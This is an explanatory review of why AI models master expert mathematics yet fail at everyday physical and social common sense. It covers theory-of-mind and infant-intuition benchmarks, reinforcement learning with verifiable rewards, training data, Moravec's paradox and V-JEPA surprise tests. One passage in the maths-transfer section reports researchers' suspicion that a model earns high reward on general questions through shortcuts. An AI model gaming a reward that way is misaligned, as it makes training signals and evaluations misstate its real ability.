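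Most of the failures may be like this. Claude Opus 5 sorted the models' wrong answers by cause and attributed only 23 per cent of the errors about beliefs and intentions to misreading an intention. It attributed 39 per cent to missing the decisive clue and 22 per cent to misidentifying a person, object or role. These categories overlap, but an experiment with tools supports the same reading. When Claude Fable 5.1 could work in many steps and inspect the material more closely, its score on social questions rose by 22 points, more than in any other area.

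LEVANTE-bench compares models with children aged 5 to 12. Its theory-of-mind task uses stories followed by questions about beliefs, questions about emotions, and "reality checks" about what is actually true. Tan and colleagues found that these three kinds of question differed in difficulty for children but were about equally hard for models. This suggests that the models were not simply making a young child's mistakes. A child who fails a false-belief question typically knows where an object is and wrongly assumes that the character in the story knows too, whereas a model that does as badly on the reality checks as on the false-belief questions may have failed to track where the object is.

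The comparison is rough because the task has only a few dozen questions, and they are public, so some models may have seen them in training. One small model's score also ranged from 41 to 60 per cent depending on how the researchers phrased the instructions.

### Shapes with goals

Infants expect people to have goals long before they can follow a story. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), tests machines for the same expectation with short silent animations of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. One shape is the "agent", and others are objects it might want.

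The design follows the infant experiments, including Woodward's study of a hand reaching for a toy. Researchers first show a system eight videos in which an agent goes to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place each time. Then the objects swap positions. In one ending, the agent goes to the same object in its new place, and in the other it goes to the other object, which is now in the old place. The researchers measure the system's largest prediction error in each ending. The system passes if that error is larger when the agent goes to the other object. Guessing would pass 50 per cent of the time.

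Gandhi's team trained several neural networks on practice videos of agents behaving normally. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) then showed 11-month-olds videos from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark over Zoom and measured how long they looked. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a hand-written model of goal-directed behaviour.

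| What the system should expect | Did infants clearly expect it? | Video-predicting network | Hand-written model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the same object after it moves | Yes | 47.6% | 99.7% |
| An efficient agent keeps taking efficient paths | Yes | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| A new agent may want something else | No | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| The agent may choose another object if it can't reach its favourite | No | 74.0% | 99.7% |
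| An agent that took needless detours may do so again | No | 50.1% | 96.6% |
| The agent fetches a key only when it needs one | No | 79.9% | 98.5% |

The network scored 99.2 per cent on efficient paths, but its other results suggest that it relied on a simple rule about how agents travel and had not learned that they want particular things. In about 70 per cent of the videos testing preferences, it predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object the agent had chosen eight times before.

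The infants did less well than the benchmark's name suggests. They clearly succeeded on only two of the six tasks, and their result on preferred objects was barely statistically significant, although it appeared in two experiments. They may have failed some of the others for incidental reasons, such as never having seen a key like the one in the videos. Still, the hand-written model scores above 90 per cent on all six tasks, and nobody has shown that babies can do that with these videos.

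A system that rated every ending equally surprising would have matched the infants' looking times better than any of the three networks in Stojnić's study. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold matched the infants more closely with a video transformer, a newer type of network, but found problems when they examined its errors. All of these networks are much smaller than the multimodal models of 2026.

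The hand-written model did so well because its designers built in the idea of a goal. It assumes that an agent picks an object and then chooses each action a with probability

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / (the sum of e^(βQ) over all possible actions)

where Q(a) is minus the cost of reaching the object by starting with action a, and β is the agent's efficiency. Suppose the agent can choose between a direct route of four steps and a detour of six. If β is 1, it takes the direct route 88 per cent of the time, and if β is 0, it picks at random. The model uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the agent's movements to its likely goal and efficiency. If the agent then does something that this estimate makes unlikely, the model rates the video as implausible.

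This works with very few examples. If the model starts with the equivalent of one past choice of a red object and one of a blue object, eight more choices of blue raise the probability it assigns to blue from 1 in 2 to 9 in 10. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the positions of the agent and objects, so it didn't have to find them in a video. They also specified what counts as an object, an obstacle and a key. Like MYCIN, the model reasons well about a situation that people have already described in its terms.

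The benchmark also tests only part of theory of mind. It covers what agents want and how they pursue it, but not what they see and believe, which Gandhi and colleagues left to later tests.

### An account of minds or patterns in stories

People commonly interpret a language model's success on these tests in two ways. One is that the model has learned enough about how minds work to predict what people will do in situations it has never encountered. The other is that it has learned how stories about minds usually go, and answers correctly when a new story is similar enough to those it has seen.

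GPT-3.5's mistake about the transparent bag fits the second interpretation, since it gave the answer to the usual story despite the changed detail. Some SimpleToM results fit it too. Several models judged behaviour somewhat better when the story involved a misleading or closed container, as in the classic test with pencils in a sweets packet. They also predicted behaviour unusually well in stories about healthcare products, perhaps because developers train models to be careful about health. Someone who generally understood what shoppers can and can't know would do about equally well whether the hidden defect was in a medicine or a can of crisps.

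The best evidence that a model has a usable account of what a person knows comes from tests where the right answer changes with that knowledge. GPT-4 could not have solved 75 per cent of Kosinski's tasks by always choosing the false belief, because each task included matching stories in which the belief was true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's large improvement after a reminder also suggests that it could connect a belief to an action, but this evidence is weaker because the reminder made an unusual story more like familiar ones, in which the text itself establishes that Mary doesn't know.

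The models in these studies had most likely learned a good deal about minds but used that knowledge unreliably. The orbit-predicting network had a similar weakness: it made excellent predictions but did not use Newton's law on new tasks. A better version of SimpleToM would pair each story with a matching one in which, for example, the crisps are in a clear plastic bag. A model that understood what Mary could see would then have to change all three of its answers.

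### When people disagree

In the Sally-Anne test, Sally will look in the basket regardless of her culture, but many social questions don't have one right answer. For example, whether a guest should take off her shoes at the door depends on the country, and sometimes on the household.

In 2024 Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts published a study of how much common sense people share, in which 2,046 people rated 4,407 claims. A claim counted as more commonsensical the more people agreed about it and the better they predicted others' agreement. Plainly worded, factual claims about the physical world scored highest. Few claims of any kind had wide agreement across a large group. People who were better at reading others' emotions tended to share more of the common view, but age and gender made little difference.

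This is a particular problem for tests of social knowledge. Guo and colleagues removed questions that their reviewers disagreed about, but they acknowledge that inferences about emotion and intention depend on culture, and that a narrow group of annotators can agree on something others would dispute. They therefore treat their theory-of-mind scores as measures of agreement with the annotators. Cultural differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 43 points, and people everywhere would interpret open panels on an aircraft in much the same way. But if a model comes within a few points of the human score, researchers will need to check whether its remaining "mistakes" are answers that people in another country would give.

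## Why expertise has been easier to train than everyday knowledge

AI became expert at mathematics before it could reliably judge whether two books fit on a shelf. This is probably in large part because a computer can check a proof but can't check many everyday judgments, such as whether a guest should have taken off her shoes. Other explanations concern the data models learn from, the number of rare situations in everyday life, and the head start evolution gave human senses.

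### Answers that a program can check

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each attempt. Algebra software can check an equation, tests can check code, and the rules of a game determine who won.

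Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The grader gives each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, for an average of 0.25. A common method subtracts the average from each score, which leaves 0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. Developers can repeat this an enormous number of times without paying anyone to read the answers. They often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training maximises

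average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so it needs some ability to begin with. Consistent with this, *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that on questions about cause and effect, models with 3 billion parameters failed to reason both before and after the training, while larger models often improved. Training can also add abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others.

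In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) compares this kind of practice with training robots in simulation. Walking learned in simulation transfers well to a real robot because the floor stays still. Hammering is harder to learn this way because the simulation has to get the forces between hand and hammer right. Nobody can yet simulate a rope or a half-full glass of wine well enough for this training. In mathematics, practice is almost the same as the real task. Developers can have a model write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes.

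The library shelf in Humanity's Sixth Sense has no such grader. Someone has to try adding two more books or study the photograph to find out whether they would fit, and the answer applies only to that shelf. A developer could simulate shelves of rigid books and calculate the answers, but the model would still have to handle real photographs, where bindings bulge and shadows look like gaps.

Developers can make such answers easier to check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) replaces the single right answer with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A rubric for the shelf might give credit for noticing that some books are leaning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites work in which combining rubrics with automatic checks did better than using either alone. But a person or a model has to write each rubric, and a model usually has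 to judge the answers. Both steps can introduce mistakes.

### Whether practice at maths carries over

The lack of a grader for everyday questions would matter less if training on maths also improved everyday knowledge. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training a model with 14 billion parameters on maths problems alone. Its score on a 2024 competition exam rose from 13.0 to 55.7 per cent. Its score on MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, such as how long events usually last, also rose, from 67.7 to 74.0 per cent.

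The researchers also trained the same model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same maths problems. Its MC-TACO score fell to 66.1 per cent with one style of solution and 38.2 per cent with another. Reinforcement learning changed the model's predictions less than imitation did, which may be why it preserved more of what the model had already learned.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared automatic graders with a reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to score whole answers. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on either 5,000 maths problems or 5,000 open-ended requests from conversations. The chat score in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which another language model preferred the trained model's reply to a reference reply, adjusted for length.

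| Training | Maths | Coding | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems, automatic grader | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on maths clearly improved coding, even though the maths problems included almost no programming. It helped much less with chat, and more training of a similar kind didn't close the gap. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, scored only 30.3 on chat.

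The last row is some evidence against the idea that expertise depends on automatic graders, because a model trained without reference answers became almost as good at maths. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's preferences. The model trained with the automatic grader did score slightly higher on the hardest competition problems (14.3 against 11.7 per cent). That advantage probably grows with difficulty, since few of the people whose preferences train a reward model could tell a valid proof of an open problem from a subtly flawed one.

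Other studies disagree about how well training on one kind of task carries over to another. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved a small model's algebra by 21.8 per cent, but in *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), training on coding lowered a model's maths score by 13.8 per cent. *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA* reports that one model's written reasoning, when given to other models, helped them much less on general questions than on checkable ones. The researchers suspect that a model can often earn a high reward on a general question by taking a shortcut, whereas a maths problem requires every step to be right.

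Most of these tests still have little to do with everyday things like puddles or string. MC-TACO comes closest, and a gain of 43 points on the competition exam came with a gain of only 6 points on it. Practice at maths therefore seems to help somewhat with everyday knowledge, but far too little to replace practice on everyday questions.

If checkable answers matter this much, models should also be weaker in expert fields without them. Wang, Long and colleagues credit training with verifiable rewards for expert-level performance in fields such as coding and maths (*To Mix or To Merge*, 2026). Zhou, Liu and colleagues note that this training does not extend naturally to law, healthcare, engineering or biology (*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models some of the work done at their organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning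 research projects (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two thirds of the standards that Epoch AI sets for its staff. Hong and colleagues also point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. Published scores may make AI look more expert than it is, because the tests favour the same kinds of task as the training.

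Checkable answers don't explain every difference in performance, however. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for maths on Epoch's index but 164 for software engineering, with 166 overall. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering and 164 overall. Programs can check answers in both fields, so something else must cause the difference, perhaps what each company chose to emphasise.

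### What children and models learn from

By the age of 20, a person has heard or read between 30 and 400 million words, according to a review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* At a steady rate, that would be 6 to 80 million words by the age of four. A large language model trains on roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much text as a 20-year-old has heard or read. Even if it needed millions of words to learn that ice melts, those words would be a small fraction of its training text.

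Children get far more information from their senses than from words. Xie and Alanwar collect estimates of how much information each sense provides. The totals below assume that a child is awake 12 hours a day, or about 17,500 hours by age four.

| Sense | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 10 million | 79 terabytes |
| Touch | 1 million | 8 terabytes |
| Hearing | 100,000 | 0.8 terabytes |

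Ten trillion tokens of text at about four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, half the figure for sight. But the estimates for the senses date from the 1980s and are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. A newer estimate of a billion bits per second for all the senses combined would bring the total by age four to about 7,900 terabytes. Much of what a child sees also repeats what she saw a moment earlier. These totals therefore can't show whether a child or a model has more useful data.

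Speech carries about 39 bits per second, roughly 1/250,000 of the estimated rate for sight, so a spoken description leaves out nearly everything the speaker can see. Reporting bias makes this worse, since people are especially likely to omit what everyone knows. A child also learns by touch how heavy a book is and how hard she has to push it, which captions and photographs don't convey.

The scores on LEVANTE-bench, which compares models with children, fit this explanation. Tan and colleagues observe that models get much more language than people and much less data of every other kind. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every maths question in part of the analysis correctly. Larger models were generally more accurate, but even the largest failed at mental rotation.

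Text can nevertheless teach a surprising amount about appearances. People born blind learn from language what animals look like, and Xie and Alanwar report that this knowledge agrees with that of sighted people in most respects, though less well on colour. Blind people have touch and hearing, which a text-only model lacks, but the finding makes it less puzzling that such a model can answer written questions about frying pans.

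Adding pictures may not be enough. When Xie and Alanwar gave six models pictures and text that conflicted, many answers copied the text. They also trained a robot-control program on images that always contained a visual tag identifying the task. The program never learned to use the tag, because the written instruction already contained the same information. Training reinforces whatever reduces the error, so if words are enough for most of the training examples, training does little to make a model use the picture. The quantity of visual data may therefore matter less than how often a model needs it to get the right answer.

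### A million kinds of situation

Everyday life may also be hard to learn because so much of it is rare. Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies fairly well, provides a simple way to see how this could work. Suppose there are a million kinds of everyday situation, and the second commonest occurs half as often as the commonest, the third a third as often, and so on. The share of encounters that the commonest k kinds account for is then

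(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

| Kinds of situation learned | Share of encounters covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of kinds learned adds only about 16 percentage points of coverage. After learning 100,000 kinds, a system would meet an unfamiliar one in about one in six encounters, even though each unfamiliar kind occurs less than once in 1.4 million encounters. Learning 1,000 kinds would cover about half of what happens in everyday life, but everything in a specialist field with only 1,000 kinds of case.

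A situation may also require several facts at once, as Davis's staked plant does. If a task needs ten independent facts and the system has each of them with probability 0.95, it has all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If a system covered 84 per cent of encounters and each required ten such facts, it would handle about half of all encounters (0.84 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50).

These figures are illustrations, because nobody has counted the kinds of everyday situation or agreed on what makes two situations the same kind. The results also depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. If frequency falls in proportion to 1/rank^1.2 instead of 1/rank, the 1,000 most common kinds cover 82 per cent of encounters, and with an exponent of 0.8 they cover 21 per cent. The model also assumes that a system learns the most common kinds first and that learning one kind never helps with another.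 The calculation for ten facts assumes that gaps in knowledge are independent. If a system tends to lack either all the facts about a situation or none of them, its chance of having all ten is closer to 95 per cent.

Larger models mostly change the last of these calculations and the assumption that each kind must be learned separately. If the chance of having each fact rises from 95 to 99 per cent, the chance of having all ten rises from 60 to 90 per cent, so a small improvement in knowledge can look like a sudden leap in common sense. A model that can combine pieces of knowledge, as people do with McCarthy's horse at a birthday party, doesn't need to have read about each combination.

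Newer models may also be better at recognising gaps in their knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining to answer, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. Accuracy rose only modestly, so such a model handles few additional situations. It is less brittle, though, because it more often warns users when it can't answer.

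Some evidence suggests that rarity matters. On Global PIQA, the best models did worse in languages with little text online, and the models tested on EWoK did worse on items with uncommon words. But rarity is a poor explanation for the remaining failures in pictures. Leading models can answer Davis's question about folding a watermelon, which hardly anyone has written about. Yet the same models get bookshelves and flags in the wind wrong, though these are among the most common things in photographs. The fact that every photograph shows a new arrangement of objects doesn't explain these failures either, because every new theorem is also a new arrangement of symbols, and models have become very good at those.

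### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Moravec's explanation that evolution has had about a billion years to develop the parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement, and that deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer" on top of them. People can see at a glance which way a flag is blowing, but they underestimate how much work this takes because they don't notice their brains doing it.

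Results with robots still fit Moravec's observation. Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public in November 2026, tests models on jobs such as making bubble tea and working as a cashier. According to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), models from the Fable and Astra families scored zero on physical manipulation. But this result doesn't favour evolution over the other explanations, because making tea also involves liquids that are hard to simulate and sensations of touch that are missing from a model's training text.

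A more serious objection is that the paradox explains failures after they happen. If a machine can't do something that people find easy, someone can always say that evolution made it easy for people. To predict anything, the explanation has to specify the order in which machines will acquire skills, presumably with the oldest skills last. That order is often wrong. Animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before anyone used a hammer, but robots learned to walk in simulation while hammering remained difficult. Conversation is much older than written arithmetic, yet language models could write fluently when, as Timothy B. Lee recalls, they still struggled with basic sums.

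Machines also learned some "easy" skills quickly. In 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and by 2023 ChatGPT could talk about almost anything. Moravec's statement was about perception and movement, so conversation is a counterexample only to the broader version of his claim. But machines have also made progress in perception, and Mitchell includes image and speech recognition among the successes of neural networks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586.

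The paradox better explains why people are surprised. People judge a task's difficulty by how much effort they notice, which is a poor measure of how hard it is to build a machine to do it. As a result, they overestimate machines at some tasks and underestimate them at others. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that machines would soon be able to do almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Ten years later, leading models could prove new theorems but still got the flag wrong.

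### Strong text and weak video

A good explanation has to account for why models score well on both expert mathematics and everyday questions in text but poorly on everyday scenes.

| Explanation | Expert maths | Everyday questions in text | Everyday scenes in pictures and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Predicts high scores | No clear prediction | Predicts low scores |
| Kind of data | No clear prediction | Predicts high scores | Predicts low scores |
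| Rare situations | High scores only if the field is small | Predicts low scores | Predicts low scores |
| Moravec's paradox | Predicts high scores | Unclear | Predicts low scores |

The kind of training data best explains why models perform differently on text and video. Models are trained on far more text about melting ice than anyone could read in a lifetime, but little of that text records which books on a particular shelf are leaning. This doesn't explain their performance in mathematics at the level of new theorems, which few people write about. Automatic graders probably made the difference there. If rarity in the training data were the whole explanation, models would do badly on strange written questions, but the leading ones no longer do. Moravec's paradox fits the broad pattern but gets too many details wrong to be much use for predicting what comes next.

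Checkable answers may also explain why some visual skills have improved faster than others. Models have improved quickly on tasks with clear outcomes, such as whether a floor plan is connected correctly, whether an assembled shelf matches its instructions, or whether a game is won. They remain weak at open-ended questions about ordinary scenes. Developers may have produced these gains by training on similar tasks with automatic graders, but more or better visual data could have had the same effect. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the companies trained on.

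## Learning as children do: starting structure, video and exploration

Automatic graders and larger collections of data change what a model learns from, but some researchers think the learner itself should be more like a child. Children may be born with knowledge that models lack. They may learn physics by predicting what they are about to see, and they certainly learn by trying things out. Researchers have built systems and tests based on each of these ideas. Many AI developers instead favour plain scaling, which means training larger networks on more data and building in as little as possible.

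### Skills without foundations

In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) try to trace two weaknesses of language models to a lack of core knowledge. Models can fail after a slight change to a task, and they fail at things people find easy. Children learn early on that hidden objects still exist and that other people see a scene from a different angle, and they build more complex skills on this core knowledge. A model that learned the complex skills without it would do well on familiar tasks but have little to fall back on when the details changed.

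Luo and colleagues consider several reasons why models might lack core knowledge. Human brains may have innate circuits for objects and people. Models may also have the knowledge but be unable to retrieve it. For example, many photographs show that distant things look smaller, but hardly any are about that fact. The order of learning may also matter, since a child learns about cups before contracts, while a model trains on both from the start.

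They conclude that none of these reasons rules out today's networks, so they propose training on many variations of child psychology experiments, generated with physics simulators. In Piaget's three-mountain task, a child looks at a model landscape and picks the picture that shows what a doll sees from another side. A simulator could move the doll and the mountains and work out the right picture each time. This would also provide the automatic grader that most everyday questions lack.

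This was still a plan in 2025. If a model trained this way got better at quite different tasks, such as predicting whether a stack of plates will fall, that would be good evidence for the theory, whereas getting better at mountain puzzles would show only that practice helps.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton took the opposite view in *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay that Luo and colleagues quote. He argued that researchers should build in only general methods that can discover how space and objects work, given enough computing power, rather than their own ideas about them. Luo and colleagues object that scaling's past success doesn't explain why it worked or show that it will fix these particular failures. But they assume that complex skills need the same foundations in a machine as in a child, which they admit may be false.

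### Whether larger models get the basics

Luo, Li and Deng also worked on CoreCognition, a large test of the theory introduced in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, from object permanence to tool use. In one kind of question, a video shows someone hiding a ball under a cup and shuffling the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The researchers tested 230 models with 11 different prompts.

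| Ability | People | o1 | GPT-4o | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88% | 57% | 53% | 64% |
| Taking another's viewpoint | 92% | 55% | 43% | 71% |
| Intuitive physics | 92% | 75% | 59% | 52% |
| Understanding intentions | 82% | 88% | 85% | 34% |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88% | 85% | 78% | 55% |
| Tool use | 92% | 98% | 97% | 91% |

OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, beat people at tool use and understanding intentions but did much worse at object permanence and taking another's viewpoint. Luo and colleagues expected this pattern. But InternVL3-78B was much better at viewpoints than at intentions, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

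Li and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Seven of the nine simpler abilities improved less with size than the advanced ones did, and viewpoint-taking got worse. The models also differed in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

To check for shortcuts, the researchers altered 45 questions so that the wording stayed the same but the opposite answer became correct. A model that understood the concept should do about equally well on both versions, but almost none did. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions.

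Models may contain some of the knowledge but have difficulty using it. Adding a short explanation of the relevant concept to the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent, the largest gain from any prompt. Training models to reason at length made no significant difference to 10 of the 12 abilities.

Supporters of scaling can reply that these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and that people have mistaken temporary failures for permanent ones before. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) translated infant experiments into text and found that Google's language model LaMDA scored at chance on the perception tasks. It suggested that a human-like understanding of objects and actions might need visual information that language can't supply. By 2026, Dhole considered most classic child-psychology tasks trivial for leading models when given as text.

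The same could happen with pictures. But leading models got better training as well as more parameters, so their progress doesn't show that size alone was enough. In LEVANTE-bench, the 2026 comparison of models with children, the larger models still failed at mental rotation.

### Infant milestones as a research plan

In 2018 the US defence agency DARPA started the Machine Common Sense programme. Gunning proposed two systems, one that would learn from experience like a child and another that would learn from the web like a research librarian. The first would learn about objects, agents and places, and researchers would test it against the milestones infants reach by 18 months.

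Moore and colleagues, who helped evaluate the programme, had built eight tests by 2022 and expected to have about 40 by the time it ended in 2024. In one, an object crosses a room and passes behind two screens. In the impossible version, it never appears in the gap between them. The researchers varied whether there were screens, whether the object was familiar, and whether it slid or flew through the air. They gave developers software that generated practice scenes, but it produced only possible events and left out some of the shapes and movements in the tests.

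On possible scenes, the systems did better when the object stayed in view. They also handled sliding objects better than thrown ones. All were more likely to call a possible scene impossible than to call an impossible scene possible.

The evaluators then planned tests in which a system must move around and fetch a hidden reward. They expected watching and acting might give different results, as they do in children. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through an obstacle, yet two-year-olds reach for a falling object as if the obstacle weren't there.

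Most of the results DARPA (2022) announced were about robots. After training in simulation, a four-legged robot could adapt to changing terrain, a two-legged one could walk while carrying sloshing liquid, and a robot hand could pick up unfamiliar objects more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for existing methods. These skills are useful, but they are little evidence of progress on the infant milestones, because a robot can learn to keep its balance under a moving load without learning what a liquid does when someone tips the container.

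PLATO, a program that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, was better evidence for starting structure. They gave it each scene already divided into objects, and it learned from simulated videos how objects move. After the equivalent of about 28 hours of video, its prediction errors were higher for impossible events than for possible ones. Similar networks without separate representations of objects did much worse. This showed that building in such representations can help, but other networks might learn to pick out objects for themselves.

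### Predicting the hidden part of a video

V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, starts without any built-in notion of an object. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, explain how it learns:

1. The training program hides part of a video.
2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a representation, which is a long list of numbers.
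3. A second network predicts the representation of the hidden part.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the full video and supplies the representation that the second network should have predicted.
5. The training program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The system does not have to predict individual pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves behind a moving car, and still represent where the car is going. The drawback, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), is that the system produces no picture for people to inspect.

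To measure "surprise", researchers show V-JEPA the start of a video and compare its predicted representation of the next frames with the actual one. If two of the predicted numbers are 0.2 and 0.9 and the actual ones are 0.3 and 0.5, the errors are 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.25. When comparing a possible video with an impossible one, the researchers count V-JEPA as correct if the impossible video has the higher average error. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

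On three tests of this kind, V-JEPA scored 98 per cent (IntPhys), 66 per cent (GRASP) and 62 per cent (InfLevel). A leading model that predicted pixels and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a now-dated multimodal model, did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA also did at least as well as people on a separate set of IntPhys videos.

Even a version trained on 128 hours of unique video scored over 70 per cent on each property in IntPhys. Its training repeated that video many times, adding up to the equivalent of 30 years of viewing. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. The IntPhys results support this for simple facts about objects, such as that they don't vanish, and are some of the best evidence for Sutton's view. They don't show how babies learn, because a baby could still have innate knowledge that a machine can do without.

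The results are weaker for interactions between objects. A smaller V-JEPA was not statistically significantly better than untrained networks at detecting violations of solidity or impossible collisions. Garrido and colleagues also used whichever amount of earlier video gave the best score for each model and property, which makes all the results look somewhat better.

Short memory is another likely cause of failure. In *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, Weihs and Kembhavi describe an InfLevel video in which a person drops a ball into a cup. If the cup has no bottom, the ball should fall through, so the viewer has to remember what the cup looked like earlier. V-JEPA usually processes three or four seconds at a time. *HERA* (2026) tests whether V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, keeps evidence that has disappeared from view, noting that good predictions don't prove this.

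Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, report that V-JEPA 2 scored only 52 per cent on IntPhys 2, the harder version of IntPhys, compared with 96 per cent for people. The model had trained on more than a million hours of video, so more video of this kind was evidently not enough to bring it close to human performance.

### When prediction error isn't surprise

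A high prediction error may just mean that a video is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with simulated videos of a falling ball. The ball fell toward either a solid platform or an opening, and it either stopped at that height or kept falling.

| | Solid platform | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | Possible | Impossible |
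| Ball keeps falling | Impossible | Possible |

On average, V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. Someone who tested only the opening would have concluded that the model understood support, but with the solid platform, its error was higher for the physically correct outcome.

The researchers then used separate videos to choose a cut-off and classified any video that scored above it as impossible. This method misclassified about 69 per cent of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform. The systems in Machine Common Sense had also raised too many false alarms.

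V-JEPA 2 does represent some relevant information. When Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its representations of IntPhys 2 videos, the classifier separated possible from impossible events 58 per cent of the time. That is modestly better than chance, and better than the 49 per cent from a model that predicted pixels. Prediction error may therefore understate what a network has learned as well as exaggerate it.

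Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the error rose in the right place. If a ball vanishes behind a box, the error should rise near the ball, not in a far corner of the picture. They compared the average error over the whole picture with the error in just the part where the impossible event was visible.

For a V-JEPA model early in its training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs of videos. Both were right on 47 pairs and both wrong on 60, and neither was right even half the time. By the end of training they disagreed on only about 11 per cent of pairs, but they had agreed just as often before training began, so agreement alone is not a sign of understanding. Another model scored 80 per cent on whether objects move continuously when the whole picture was used, but only 54 per cent when just the relevant part was used, so much of its apparent success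 came from elsewhere in the picture.

Newer training methods have brought small gains. *Time-JEPA* (2026) trains a model on physical measurements recorded over time as well as video. The model scored 57.8 per cent on the harder level of GRASP, 2.2 points above a comparable model trained further on video alone.

### Predictions for language models

Researchers have also tried to teach multimodal models to predict what happens in a scene. In *WOVEN*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a video generator to show scenes before, during and after an action, then turned these scenes into 36,076 multiple-choice questions. A model might have to choose how a kitchen will look after someone moves a pan, or work out which action links two pictures. The models predict only by answering questions, without a separate predictor like V-JEPA's.

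GPT-5.4, the best of 38 existing models, scored 65.8 per cent, compared with 92.3 per cent for people. When asked to pick the frames immediately before and after a given one, it scored 27 per cent, about the same as guessing, while people scored 92 per cent.

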